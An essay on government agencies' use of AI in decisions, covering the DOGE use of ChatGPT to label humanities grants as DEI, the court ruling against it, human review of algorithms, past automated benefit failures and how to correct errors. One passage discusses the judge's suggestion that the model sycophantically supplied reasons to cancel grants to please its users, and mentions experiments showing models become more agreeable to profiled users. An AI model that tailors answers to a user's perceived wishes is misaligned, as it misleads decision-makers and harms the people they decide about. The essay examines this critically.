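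President Trump had told agencies to end grants related to DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body the president had created that January, met the agency's leaders and soon took over the review. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had filed some of the results under "Craziest Grants".

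Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had rated not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to answer yes or no, with an explanation of under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how the model interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a whaling museum whose description mentioned an "inclusive" exhibition. McMahon suggests that the model may have inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand".

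That would fit the experiments on sycophancy, but the judge inferred it, and the opinion describes no test of it. Fox's phrase "at all" is another possible cause. Almost any cultural project relates to diversity in some way, so a model that was not sycophantic could have given many of the same answers. The model also answered no to some descriptions. To separate the two explanations, someone could define DEI, ask whether it was a project's main purpose, and then ask again with wording that hinted at the opposite answer.

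Two of the grants, both about veterans, come close to a paired test. The model answered yes for a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a programme of war literature for veterans, serving troops and, in separate forums, the West Texas community, and its output stated that the programme "focuses on veterans". The descriptions also differed in other ways, so a proper test would change only the words "Chinese American" and run the question again, which NEH could have done in minutes.

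Fox pasted the model's explanations into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent them to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he objected that some of the rationales showed no DEI component and said the grants they covered should continue, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's name on them and sent them from an address outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

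The notice quoted in the opinion cites the president's agenda and a change in funding priorities. It mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a scholar who received it could not have responded to the rationale in the spreadsheet.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon ruled for the grant holders on three grounds.

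The first was that DOGE lacked authority. Congress gave the power over grants to the head of NEH, not to DOGE, and an executive order cannot create a power that Congress withheld. McDonald testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but the judge found that the emails contradicted him and that his signature was only a "fig leaf".

The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants pay for other people's work, and officials had cancelled them because they associated the projects with a disfavoured viewpoint. Officials also violated the First Amendment by targeting grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. It did not matter whether the DEI label was accurate, because the label led to cancellation either way.

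Finally, the judge held that the government had denied equal protection by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick grants. Fox testified that a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in 1873, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race." Courts allow racial classifications only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the judge held that the government's classifications would have failed even the most lenient test.

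The court did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act. ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) announces a victory "on all counts", which is easy to misread as including this claim. McMahon left it open because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it, and because winning it would have given the plaintiffs nothing more. The case is therefore not a precedent for the argument that an undefined prompt makes a decision arbitrary.

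The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. An agency that adopts AI classifications in its official acts is constitutionally responsible for them. Fox also said, when asked, that he had done nothing to make sure that the way the model interpreted DEI would not discriminate by race. In Britain, that omission could breach the equality duty, as the police's failure to investigate bias did in *Bridges*.

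The plaintiffs could prove all this only because the court had insisted on seeing how the government made its decisions. The government first produced 27 documents as the official record, none of which showed the use of AI. On 18 December 2025 the court ruled that the record must include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, called the record "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed its files in good faith. The government had until 16 January to hand over the rest and until 30 January to make four officials available for questioning, according to the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026). It then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the ChatGPT material. Under the order's definition of the record,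 an agency would have to include the AI prompts and outputs its officials relied on, although the order did not single out AI.

The final ruling declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. It did not order immediate payment, because claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in another court. No appeal court appears to have reviewed the ruling by early December 2026. ACLS has an appeal, filed in August 2025, against an earlier order that dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). The May ruling is most open to challenge on jurisdiction. If a higher court decided that the whole dispute was about contracts, it could overturn the ruling without reconsidering what McMahon said about AI.

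The refusal to separate the government from its tool is the most useful part for a benefits agency. The findings on discrimination will help fewer claimants, because Fox used protected characteristics openly and defended doing so under oath, but a claimant who gets a worse recommendation because of her spelling may find that nobody intended it.

### An assistant that learns from each official

Fox's instructions shaped the model's answers because he typed them in every time. An assistant that remembers its users can pick up an official's leanings without being told. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes one method. When a user edits the model's draft, a model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes. For each new task, the software finds the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks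 and adds them to the model's input.

The researchers tested this on summaries and emails, where the preferences were about style. In a benefits office, the same method might record that an official "prefers concise letters" or that she "removes unsupported claims about childcare". The second note could cause her next draft to leave out a parent's explanation for missing an appointment, even though it looks like a style preference.

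Whether such an assistant widens the differences between officials depends on how it uses what it learns. Suppose two officials handle similar borderline cases, and one accepts 60% of claimants' reasons and the other 40%. Each now adopts the assistant's draft in half of the cases, chosen at random, and decides the rest as before. If *p* is an official's original acceptance rate, *s* is the share of drafts that recommend acceptance, and *a* is the share of drafts the official adopts, the new acceptance rate is

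(1 − a)p + as.

| Assistant | Official A accepts | Official B accepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Same drafts for both, half recommending acceptance | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Drafts that match each official's past mix of results | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Drafts that always give each official's more common result | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The shared assistant halves the gap, and an assistant that reproduces each official's past mix leaves it unchanged. An assistant that turns each official's mild tendency into a fixed recommendation triples it. A model could do something like this if its stored profile said only that an official "usually accepts childcare explanations". In experiments, adding a profile of the person asking has also made models more agreeable, which would widen the gap too.

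Real officials would choose drafts rather than adopt them at random, probably accepting the ones they already agreed with. This would weaken the effect of every version. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this in a benefits office, so the table shows what could happen, not how often it does.

An agency can keep most of the convenience of personalisation by storing only settings that the official chooses, such as letter length or the order of headings. The software should not learn from edits that change the facts, the evidence or the result, though these edits are still useful to the agency as a whole. If eight officials keep correcting the same sentence, somebody responsible for policy should review it and either change the draft for everyone or explain to them why the sentence is right.

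### How far officials differ without AI

Officials' decisions vary a great deal even without an assistant. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

Raw rates can mislead if judges receive different kinds of case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to allow for this in *Asylum* (2016). It estimated that the chance of an applicant with average characteristics being granted asylum varied between judges by 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative, and by 57 points for those who applied to avoid deportation. The GAO could not measure the strength of each person's evidence, so some of the variation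 may have been justified.

Decisions on disability benefits also vary with the official who makes them. In *Social Security Disability* (2017), the GAO estimated that the chance of winning a typical claim at a hearing could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Before the hearing stage, examiners decide claims on paper. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used the near-random assignment of files to those examiners to estimate that about 23% of applicants could have received a different initial decision from a stricter or more lenient examiner.

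Most of the shifts researchers have measured when a model receives signs of a user's identity are far smaller than 46 points. However, variation between judges and variation between groups harm people differently. A claimant who draws a strict judge is unlucky, but the next claimant of the same background may draw a lenient one. A model that is slightly harsher on people who write poorly will be harsher on them in every office that uses it. An agency should therefore compare an assistant with its officials on both the spread between decision-makers and the gap between groups.

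### Whether officials correct bad advice

Human review depends on officials noticing when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. Green also warned that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails.

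From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They reportedly made so few changes because they lacked time, feared what supervisors would say or believed the software was objective.

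Officials should rarely change good advice, so a low rate of changes does not by itself prove that they are reviewing it carelessly. To interpret the rate, the agency has to know how often the advice is wrong. If an assistant is wrong in 5% of cases and officials change 1% of its recommendations, they correct at most a fifth of its mistakes.

Officials can do better than this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave call screeners a risk score for each family. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The screeners did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records, whereas Fox and Cavanaugh had only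 the few sentences they had given the model.

Experiments on public decisions give mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because that experiment took place soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud. If so, knowing about a real failure may make officials more careful, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

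Officials can also introduce unfairness when they override software. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The default for people at low or moderate risk was release without payment. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. An agency that welcomes every override as a sign of independent judgment would miss this disparity.

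The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as officials do when they decide whether to follow a recommendation. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Most of the AI systems tested were much weaker than current models, and as models improve, human review may make the results worse in more tasks.

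The law may require an official's judgment even where the software is more accurate on average, and a claimant with an unusual case needs someone who can depart from the usual answer. An agency therefore has to make officials' review of the software's advice good enough to be worth having.

### What a reviewer needs

Time comes first because agencies usually buy assistants to save it. Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and used to spend 45 minutes on each case, including writing the letter. The assistant now drafts the letter, so managers cut the allowance to 15 minutes. The official no longer has time to read the file properly, so the signature on the letter is weaker evidence that they did. The agency should measure how long a proper reading takes and protect that time before it counts any savings. In the NEH case, the men from DOGE deliberately hurried the process.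 Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", and McMahon records Cavanaugh's admission that there was no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the assistant, namely the claimant's own words and documents, with a link from each statement in the summary to the page that supports it. The official should know which parts of a draft a model wrote, which McDonald did not know. An official can check the statements in a summary but will not notice a fact it leaves out, so software could list the documents and claimant messages that the summary did not use.

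The order in which the official receives all this matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting a model's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, though participants liked them less. The task was about the nutritional content of meals, so the result may not carry over to benefit claims. It is still a good reason to ask officials to record a provisional view on the disputed point, such as whether the parent had a good reason, before they see the recommendation. Doing this in every routine case would use up the time it is meant to protect, so an agency could reserve it for refusals, penalties and a random sample of awards.

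Officials need the authority to disagree in practice as well as on paper. McDonald had the legal power to save the grants and could tell that some of the rationales made no sense, but he deferred to two people who had no power over the grants. A benefits official is much more junior and may have a target for agreeing with the software, or a manager who asks about every disagreement. Officials should be able to reject a recommendation without prior approval, and agreeing with the assistant should not count towards their performance rating.

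Many systems ask officials for a written reason only when they reject the advice, which makes agreeing easier, especially when they are tired. The agency could instead ask for one sentence in both cases, stating the fact that decided the matter. An official could write "the school confirmed the child was absent that day", but not just "I agree".

The record should contain the input to the assistant, its original draft, the official's changes and the reason for the result. McDonald's email of 1 April was some of the best evidence in the NEH case because it recorded his objection and showed who was really deciding. The officials had used the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete automatically. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages. The judge refused because they had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them and had won without it. A claimant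 whose case depended on the missing messages would have great difficulty proving it.

An agency can also use records to test its reviewers. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage to check that screeners are paying attention. A benefits agency could do the same with invented case files in which the assistant's draft contains a known mistake, such as arrears wrongly counted as savings. The files must never reach a payment system or a real claimant. If officials miss most of the planted mistakes, the agency should stop describing their review as a safeguard until it has fixed the cause.

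### Making officials more consistent

The wide differences between human decision-makers are the best argument for giving officials an assistant. A claimant whose chance of success depends on which official handles her file is not getting equal treatment, and training and guidance have not solved this. Ordinary quality control can fail too. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus, 2019) found that a programme of legal review for randomly selected draft decisions at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts overturned the board.

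In every case, a shared assistant can ask the official whether anyone else could have looked after the child, show the same passage of guidance and point out that a claimant's bank statements end six days too early. It can do this without recommending a result. The Social Security Administration already uses a tool called Insight to look for possible mistakes in draft disability decisions, such as a conclusion that does not fit the findings about what a claimant can do. The judge can correct the draft or ignore the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho, Ray and Tsang, 2022) describes how staff who knew the work developed Insight.

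An assistant could tell an official how colleagues have decided similar cases. For example, it might report that they accepted 34 of the last 40 explanations involving a sick child and no other carer. This would help an official notice that they are unusually strict. But past decisions may reflect a shared mistake, and officials may start to treat a figure like 34 out of 40 as a rule, which would fetter their discretion. The assistant should therefore wait until the official has recorded a provisional view, then show the figure together with what distinguished the six refusals.

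The main objection is that officials may come to agree on the wrong answer. When they differ, at least some claimants get what they are owed, and a claimant's adviser who sees two opposite decisions on the same facts has a reason to appeal. If every official uses the same mistaken draft, the contrast disappears. An agency can preserve some independent judgment by having a second official decide a random sample of cases without the assistant. Disagreements between the two officials would reveal mistakes that everyone using the assistant had stopped noticing.

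The agency should also test whether the assistant makes decisions more consistent. It could allocate cases at random, give the shared assistant to half of its officials and let the others work as before. After several months, it would compare how much acceptance rates vary between officials in each group. An independent panel would then redecide a sample of cases from both groups without knowing which involved the assistant. If the assistant reduces the variation between officials but the panel finds more wrong refusals, the agency should change the drafts or withdraw them, because greater consistency does not justify denying money to more eligible claimants.

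## Correcting errors and handling model changes

When every official works from the same draft, one mistake can affect claimants across the country. An official who misreads a rule mostly harms the claimants on her own caseload, and she or a colleague may catch the mistake on the next file. Software repeats a mistake in every similar case until somebody fixes it. The agency could recognise the pattern, but each affected claimant sees only one letter, so the error looks to them like bad luck or their own mistake.

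Personalisation makes a repeated error harder to find. Suppose an assistant wrongly counts arrears of a disability benefit as savings. If it writes a new answer for each person, it might tell one that her savings are too high, ask another for bank statements and never mention the benefit to a third. Other people with arrears might get the right answer because they phrased the question differently, and the agency could cite those answers as evidence that nothing was wrong.

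None of the four best-documented mass failures involved a language model. Each was easier to trace than a fault in a personalised assistant would be, yet correcting them took years.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on people's fortnightly earnings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that the scheme took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period and compared the result with what people had reported.

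Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. If the software spread her wages over the whole year, it would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the last 13, when she had correctly reported no earnings. It would then treat her as having hidden A$13,000. Unless she could explain the difference, the government would record a debt, which it could recover from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

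The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Its lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on income averaging, but *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) reports that they corrected only one in 2,000 robodebts. The rulings were unpublished and the government did not appeal against them, so each helped only the person whose debt was under review. When legal aid lawyers took Madeleine Masterton's case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which could have left the judge with nothing to decide. The government finally conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato,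 that income averaging was not a valid basis for a debt.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts and settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to challenge the settlement. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People the government had collected money from can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence and ask for more. The settlement also covers psychiatric illness in people who lost someone close to them, where a robodebt contributed to the death.

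About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29% of those who received unlawful debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

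Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), one contractor recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find fraud. MiDAS searched people's records for discrepancies and sent them multiple-choice questionnaires. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of one of the lawsuits, says that failing to return the questionnaire, or choosing certain answers, led to a finding of fraud. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) adds that the questionnaires did not explain what had raised suspicion and that the system spread income over time, as Robodebt did.

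Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along and returned his money.

Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, with an error rate of up to 93%. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. The fault emerged when people contested the accusations and their lawyers discovered that the agency had no evidence. The agency changed the system in 2015 and repaid money it had taken, but Bauserman and others also wanted compensation for the harm.

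In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The state agreed that October to settle the case for $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

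Carr puts the number of people covered at about 3,000, so the settlement averaged roughly $6,700 each before any deductions. It covered only people who had lost money without a chance to give their side, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), so most of the 40,000 received nothing from it.

### Dutch parents and a missing receipt

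Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the childcare cost themselves. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for checking, and for several years the model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then asked the selected parents for proof of what they had paid.

The worst harm came after selection. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, even if she was a few hundred euros short. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court for these cases accepted the authority's reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

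In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency unfairly, and recommended compensation. Two MPs and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents and gradually established that the problem was much larger. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and compensation has cost billions. The data protection regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

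A paired test could have exposed the use of nationality, but even if the model had selected parents fairly, officials would still have made ruinous demands of them. An agency therefore also has to examine what happens after the software produces its result.

### Missing categories in Tennessee

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people, who can qualify through dozens of categories. One category protects some people who lost the disability payment SSI after receiving Social Security. TennCare must disregard certain later increases in their Social Security when it tests their income. Software that checks only current income can reject these people because it doesn't check whether they once received SSI.

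In March 2019 TennCare launched a new eligibility system called TEDS. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming errors and design defects had stopped the system from consistently considering every eligibility category, including those for disabled people. TennCare often held the necessary information, but TEDS did not use it. TennCare nevertheless told people in its notices that it had considered every basis for eligibility.

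Other policies made the errors harder to correct. Notices cited a 95-page collection of regulations, and TennCare refused hearings to people who it believed had not raised a valid dispute about the facts. If someone missed a deadline and said that TennCare's letter had never arrived, TennCare did not accept that statement alone as a good reason. It had sent one notice to a horse pasture, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*.

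In 2019, a newspaper investigation exposed earlier problems with TennCare's paper forms. Thirty-five children and adults sued in 2020, alleging that the new process had affected about 250,000 people. Selendy Gay (2024), one of the law firms that represented them, put the class at more than 100,000. After a five-day trial, the judge ruled on 26 August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and disability law. He wrote that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get healthcare they were entitled to.

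The claimants wanted TennCare to restore coverage until it had reviewed each case properly, and to tell people how to seek past benefits. They had not asked for damages. The court ordered the parties to mediate, with a hearing on remedies if that failed (Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*). No settlement or order on remedies appears to have followed by early December 2026.

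### The same question in May and June

TEDS reached the wrong result because of how programmers had built it, and they could correct it by changing the code. If an agency's assistant uses a language model, its answers may change even though nobody at the agency edited anything. Suppose a woman with £17,000 in savings, including £2,500 in disability benefit arrears, asks in May whether she can claim Universal Credit. The assistant tells her that she has too much money. The supplier then updates the model, and in June the assistant tells her neighbour, who has the same savings and arrears, to leave out the arrears and claim.

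Legislation also treats people differently before and after a set date, but a legislature publishes the date and can protect people who already receive a benefit. Neither woman would know that the model had changed. The agency might not know either, because a model's results can change while its name and version number stay the same, as Simpson and colleagues found with their spacecraft rules.

The duty of consistency allows an agency to change its approach for a good reason, such as correcting a mistake. The agency does not have to repeat to the neighbour the wrong answer it gave in May. But once it knows that the June answer is right, it knows that it misled the first woman, and it should look for everyone else it misled.

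Average results can hide errors that an update introduces. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 test cases through the old and new versions, repeating each case several times to allow for chance. Both versions tell 600 people that they qualify, but the new one changes 30 answers from yes to no and 30 from no to yes. The new version is right in 45 of these 60 cases and the old version in 15, so accuracy rises by three percentage points. If 100,000 people ask similar questions each month, the update corrects 4,500 monthly answers and introduces 1,500 new errors.

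American equality law gives little help to people disadvantaged by a change. In one of the MiDAS lawsuits, claimants argued that the state had treated them worse than earlier claimants whose cases officials had reviewed. According to Midpage's summary, the appeal court found that they had not plausibly alleged that anyone had intentionally singled them out. Their due process claim, however, survived. Someone who got a wrong answer in May would probably also do better to challenge that answer than to argue that people who asked in June got a better one.

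### Caputo's proposals

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American law treat some model updates as rule changes. The article describes a "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but courts and the public struggle to check expert decisions, and the procedures meant to help them do so have accumulated until they obstruct government. Caputo thinks AI could ease this problem if the law required agencies to document and test it properly. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

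An agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, test results for different groups, known weaknesses, monitoring and contract terms. It would also name the officials responsible and log every change. The dossier would form part of the official record, so a claimant could argue in court that the agency had tested the system badly or ignored a known fault.

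If the model changed materially, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. To judge whether a change is material, Caputo suggests looking at whether it affects outcomes, the factors behind them, particular groups or the basic design of the system. If the update in substance changed the standard that people have to meet, the agency would have to follow the ordinary procedure for amending a rule.

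Under "deference to audit", courts would also presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had completed the required tests, kept its logs and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy in general.

Caputo anticipates the objection that this adds more procedure, and replies that one audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the work it oversees. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems. This is a real possibility for a personalised assistant, because every new source of information about users adds combinations to test. Reusing the same test cases after each update would reduce the cost somewhat.

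Robodebt's software averaged incomes as its designers intended, so it could have passed an audit of whether it worked as specified, even though the rule it applied was unlawful. Caputo would have courts defer only on technical matters, so they would still judge the rule themselves. But technical and legal matters are hard to separate with a language model, because its reading of "good reason" is both a technical result and an interpretation of the law. Judges should not defer on that reading merely because the model passed an audit.

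The presumption could also leave too much work to claimants. Someone who has lost a few weeks' benefit cannot pay an expert to find a flaw in a dossier, although a charity might do so for a whole group. Much would depend on the auditors. Caputo recognises that an agency's own staff may share its blind spots and would add external government auditors, with central review for the most important systems. Caputo would reserve intensive scrutiny for systems with greater impact, and distinguishes the risks of a website chatbot that personalises answers to common questions from those of a system that refuses benefits. Yet a chatbot that wrongly discourages people from claiming can cost them as much as a refusal, and they receive no decision to challenge.

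Finally, agencies need more than overall rates to test for a material change. In the example of the 1,000 cases, 60 cases changed but the share of people told that they qualify stayed the same, so an agency that looked only at that share would give no notice.

### From a log to a corrected payment

An agency can adopt much of this without waiting for legislation. It first needs a record that lets it reconstruct each answer.

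| What to record | How the agency can use it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | Separate answers given before and after an update |
| Standing instructions and any rules engine version | Check whether the agency's own edit caused the fault |
| The passages retrieved and when officials last changed them | Find everyone whose answer relied on an outdated page |
| The facts used and where each came from | Find people in the same position who used different words |
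| The exact output and a code for its conclusion | Establish what the user was told and compare results |

The log will contain sensitive information, so the agency has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps the full conversations. But the retention period has to allow for how long disputes can last. GOV.UK Chat's operators keep conversations for 12 months, while in 2026 the Australian courts were still dealing with debts from 2015. One compromise is to delete the conversation after a year but keep the version, sources, relevant facts and conclusion for as long as a claim can still be corrected.

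The agency should then run a fixed set of cases, including its paired tests, before every change to the model, instructions, documents or memory. It should also run them on a schedule, in case the supplier has changed something without notice. The contract should require advance notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available. The agency can also send copies of real questions to the new version without showing users its answers. Releasing the new version to a random tenth of users would be a more realistic trial, but the agency would be deliberately giving different answers to people with the same facts.

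A lawyer should read every case where the conclusion changes. If the new answer is wrong, the agency should delay the update or block the affected topic. If the old answer was wrong, the agency should install the correction and start looking for people who received the wrong answer. Keeping some test cases secret from the supplier and the staff who write the instructions prevents them from fixing only the examples they know.

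To find those people, the agency should search for the facts of a case and the conclusion given, rather than particular phrases. For the arrears error, it would look for everyone who had received a negative answer about savings and had either mentioned a recent back payment or had one on record. The code on refusal letters, such as "Savings 1, version 3", would identify formal decisions made under the same rule.

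The agency should then estimate how many people the search missed. Suppose the log holds 40,000 answers about savings and the search flags 1,200. Staff check a random 500 of the other 38,800 and find three with the same error. That is 0.6%, which suggests about 230 missed cases. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be between about 50 and 680, and the agency should widen the search and sample again.

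Victims should not have to prove anything again to have their cases reopened. All four agencies took away money or coverage when people did not reply or paperwork was missing, and a correction that relies on replies and paperwork will miss people for the same reasons. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions can revise a benefit decision at any time because of an official error. The definition refers to errors by an officer, so the department should state in writing that it treats the software's errors as its own. It has searched its files for underpaid people before, in a state pension exercise that began in 2021 and paid more than £700 million in arrears to over 100,000 people.

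People who received only advice have no decision to reopen, so the agency should invite them to claim. It should backdate the claim or, if the law does not allow backdating, compensate them.

Some errors will have gone in the claimant's favour. The department can legally recover overpaid Universal Credit even if the overpayment was its own fault. If it plans to do so, people may be afraid to answer its letters. Before it contacts anyone, it should decide whether to waive these debts, at least for people who gave correct information.

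The notice should explain what went wrong, which of the person's answers or payments it affected, and what the agency has done about it. If the agency has current bank details and knows the amount, it can pay people without requiring an application. Otherwise it should try to reach people in more than one way, and avoid revealing sensitive facts in a message that someone else might read. America.gov does not ask visitors to create an account, so its operators may have no way to reach someone who received a wrong answer. Such a service could give each conversation a reference number and publish a list of corrected errors, so that people who saved their number could check whether an error affected them.

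### Who can make an agency do this?

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, describes judicial review as "not well-suited to scrutinising decisions made using ADM" (automated decision-making) in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025). A claimant normally has three months to challenge a decision, and the judge sees mainly the documents in that case. If the claimant wins, the agency usually has to decide again, but it may never have to look for other people affected by the same error. The agency can also often end the case by giving the claimant what she wants, as the Australian government tried to do with Masterton.

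Tomlinson and McGurk report in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* that very few British disputes about government AI have reached a full ruling, and that one department openly argued that losing such a case could disrupt a significant part of its operations. A court may hesitate to declare a system unlawful if millions of payments depend on it. Caputo suggests sending the matter back to the agency without cancelling every decision. This would avoid some of the disruption, but the court would then have to set deadlines and check that the agency met them.

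Courts have still done what no other body managed. The threat of a judgment ended Robodebt, and a trial established what was wrong with TEDS. Judges can decide whether a rule is lawful and force an agency to hand over documents. But they are poorly placed to notice a fault early, because a victim must first recognise it and find a lawyer.

Class actions help with that last problem by combining losses too small to justify separate cases. They can also expose a common cause. In Tennessee the judge certified 15 shared issues, many of them about information that the notices left out. Claimants who received different texts from a personalised assistant would have to focus on a shared cause, such as the model version, the instructions or the lack of testing. The agency's log and test results could provide evidence of this.

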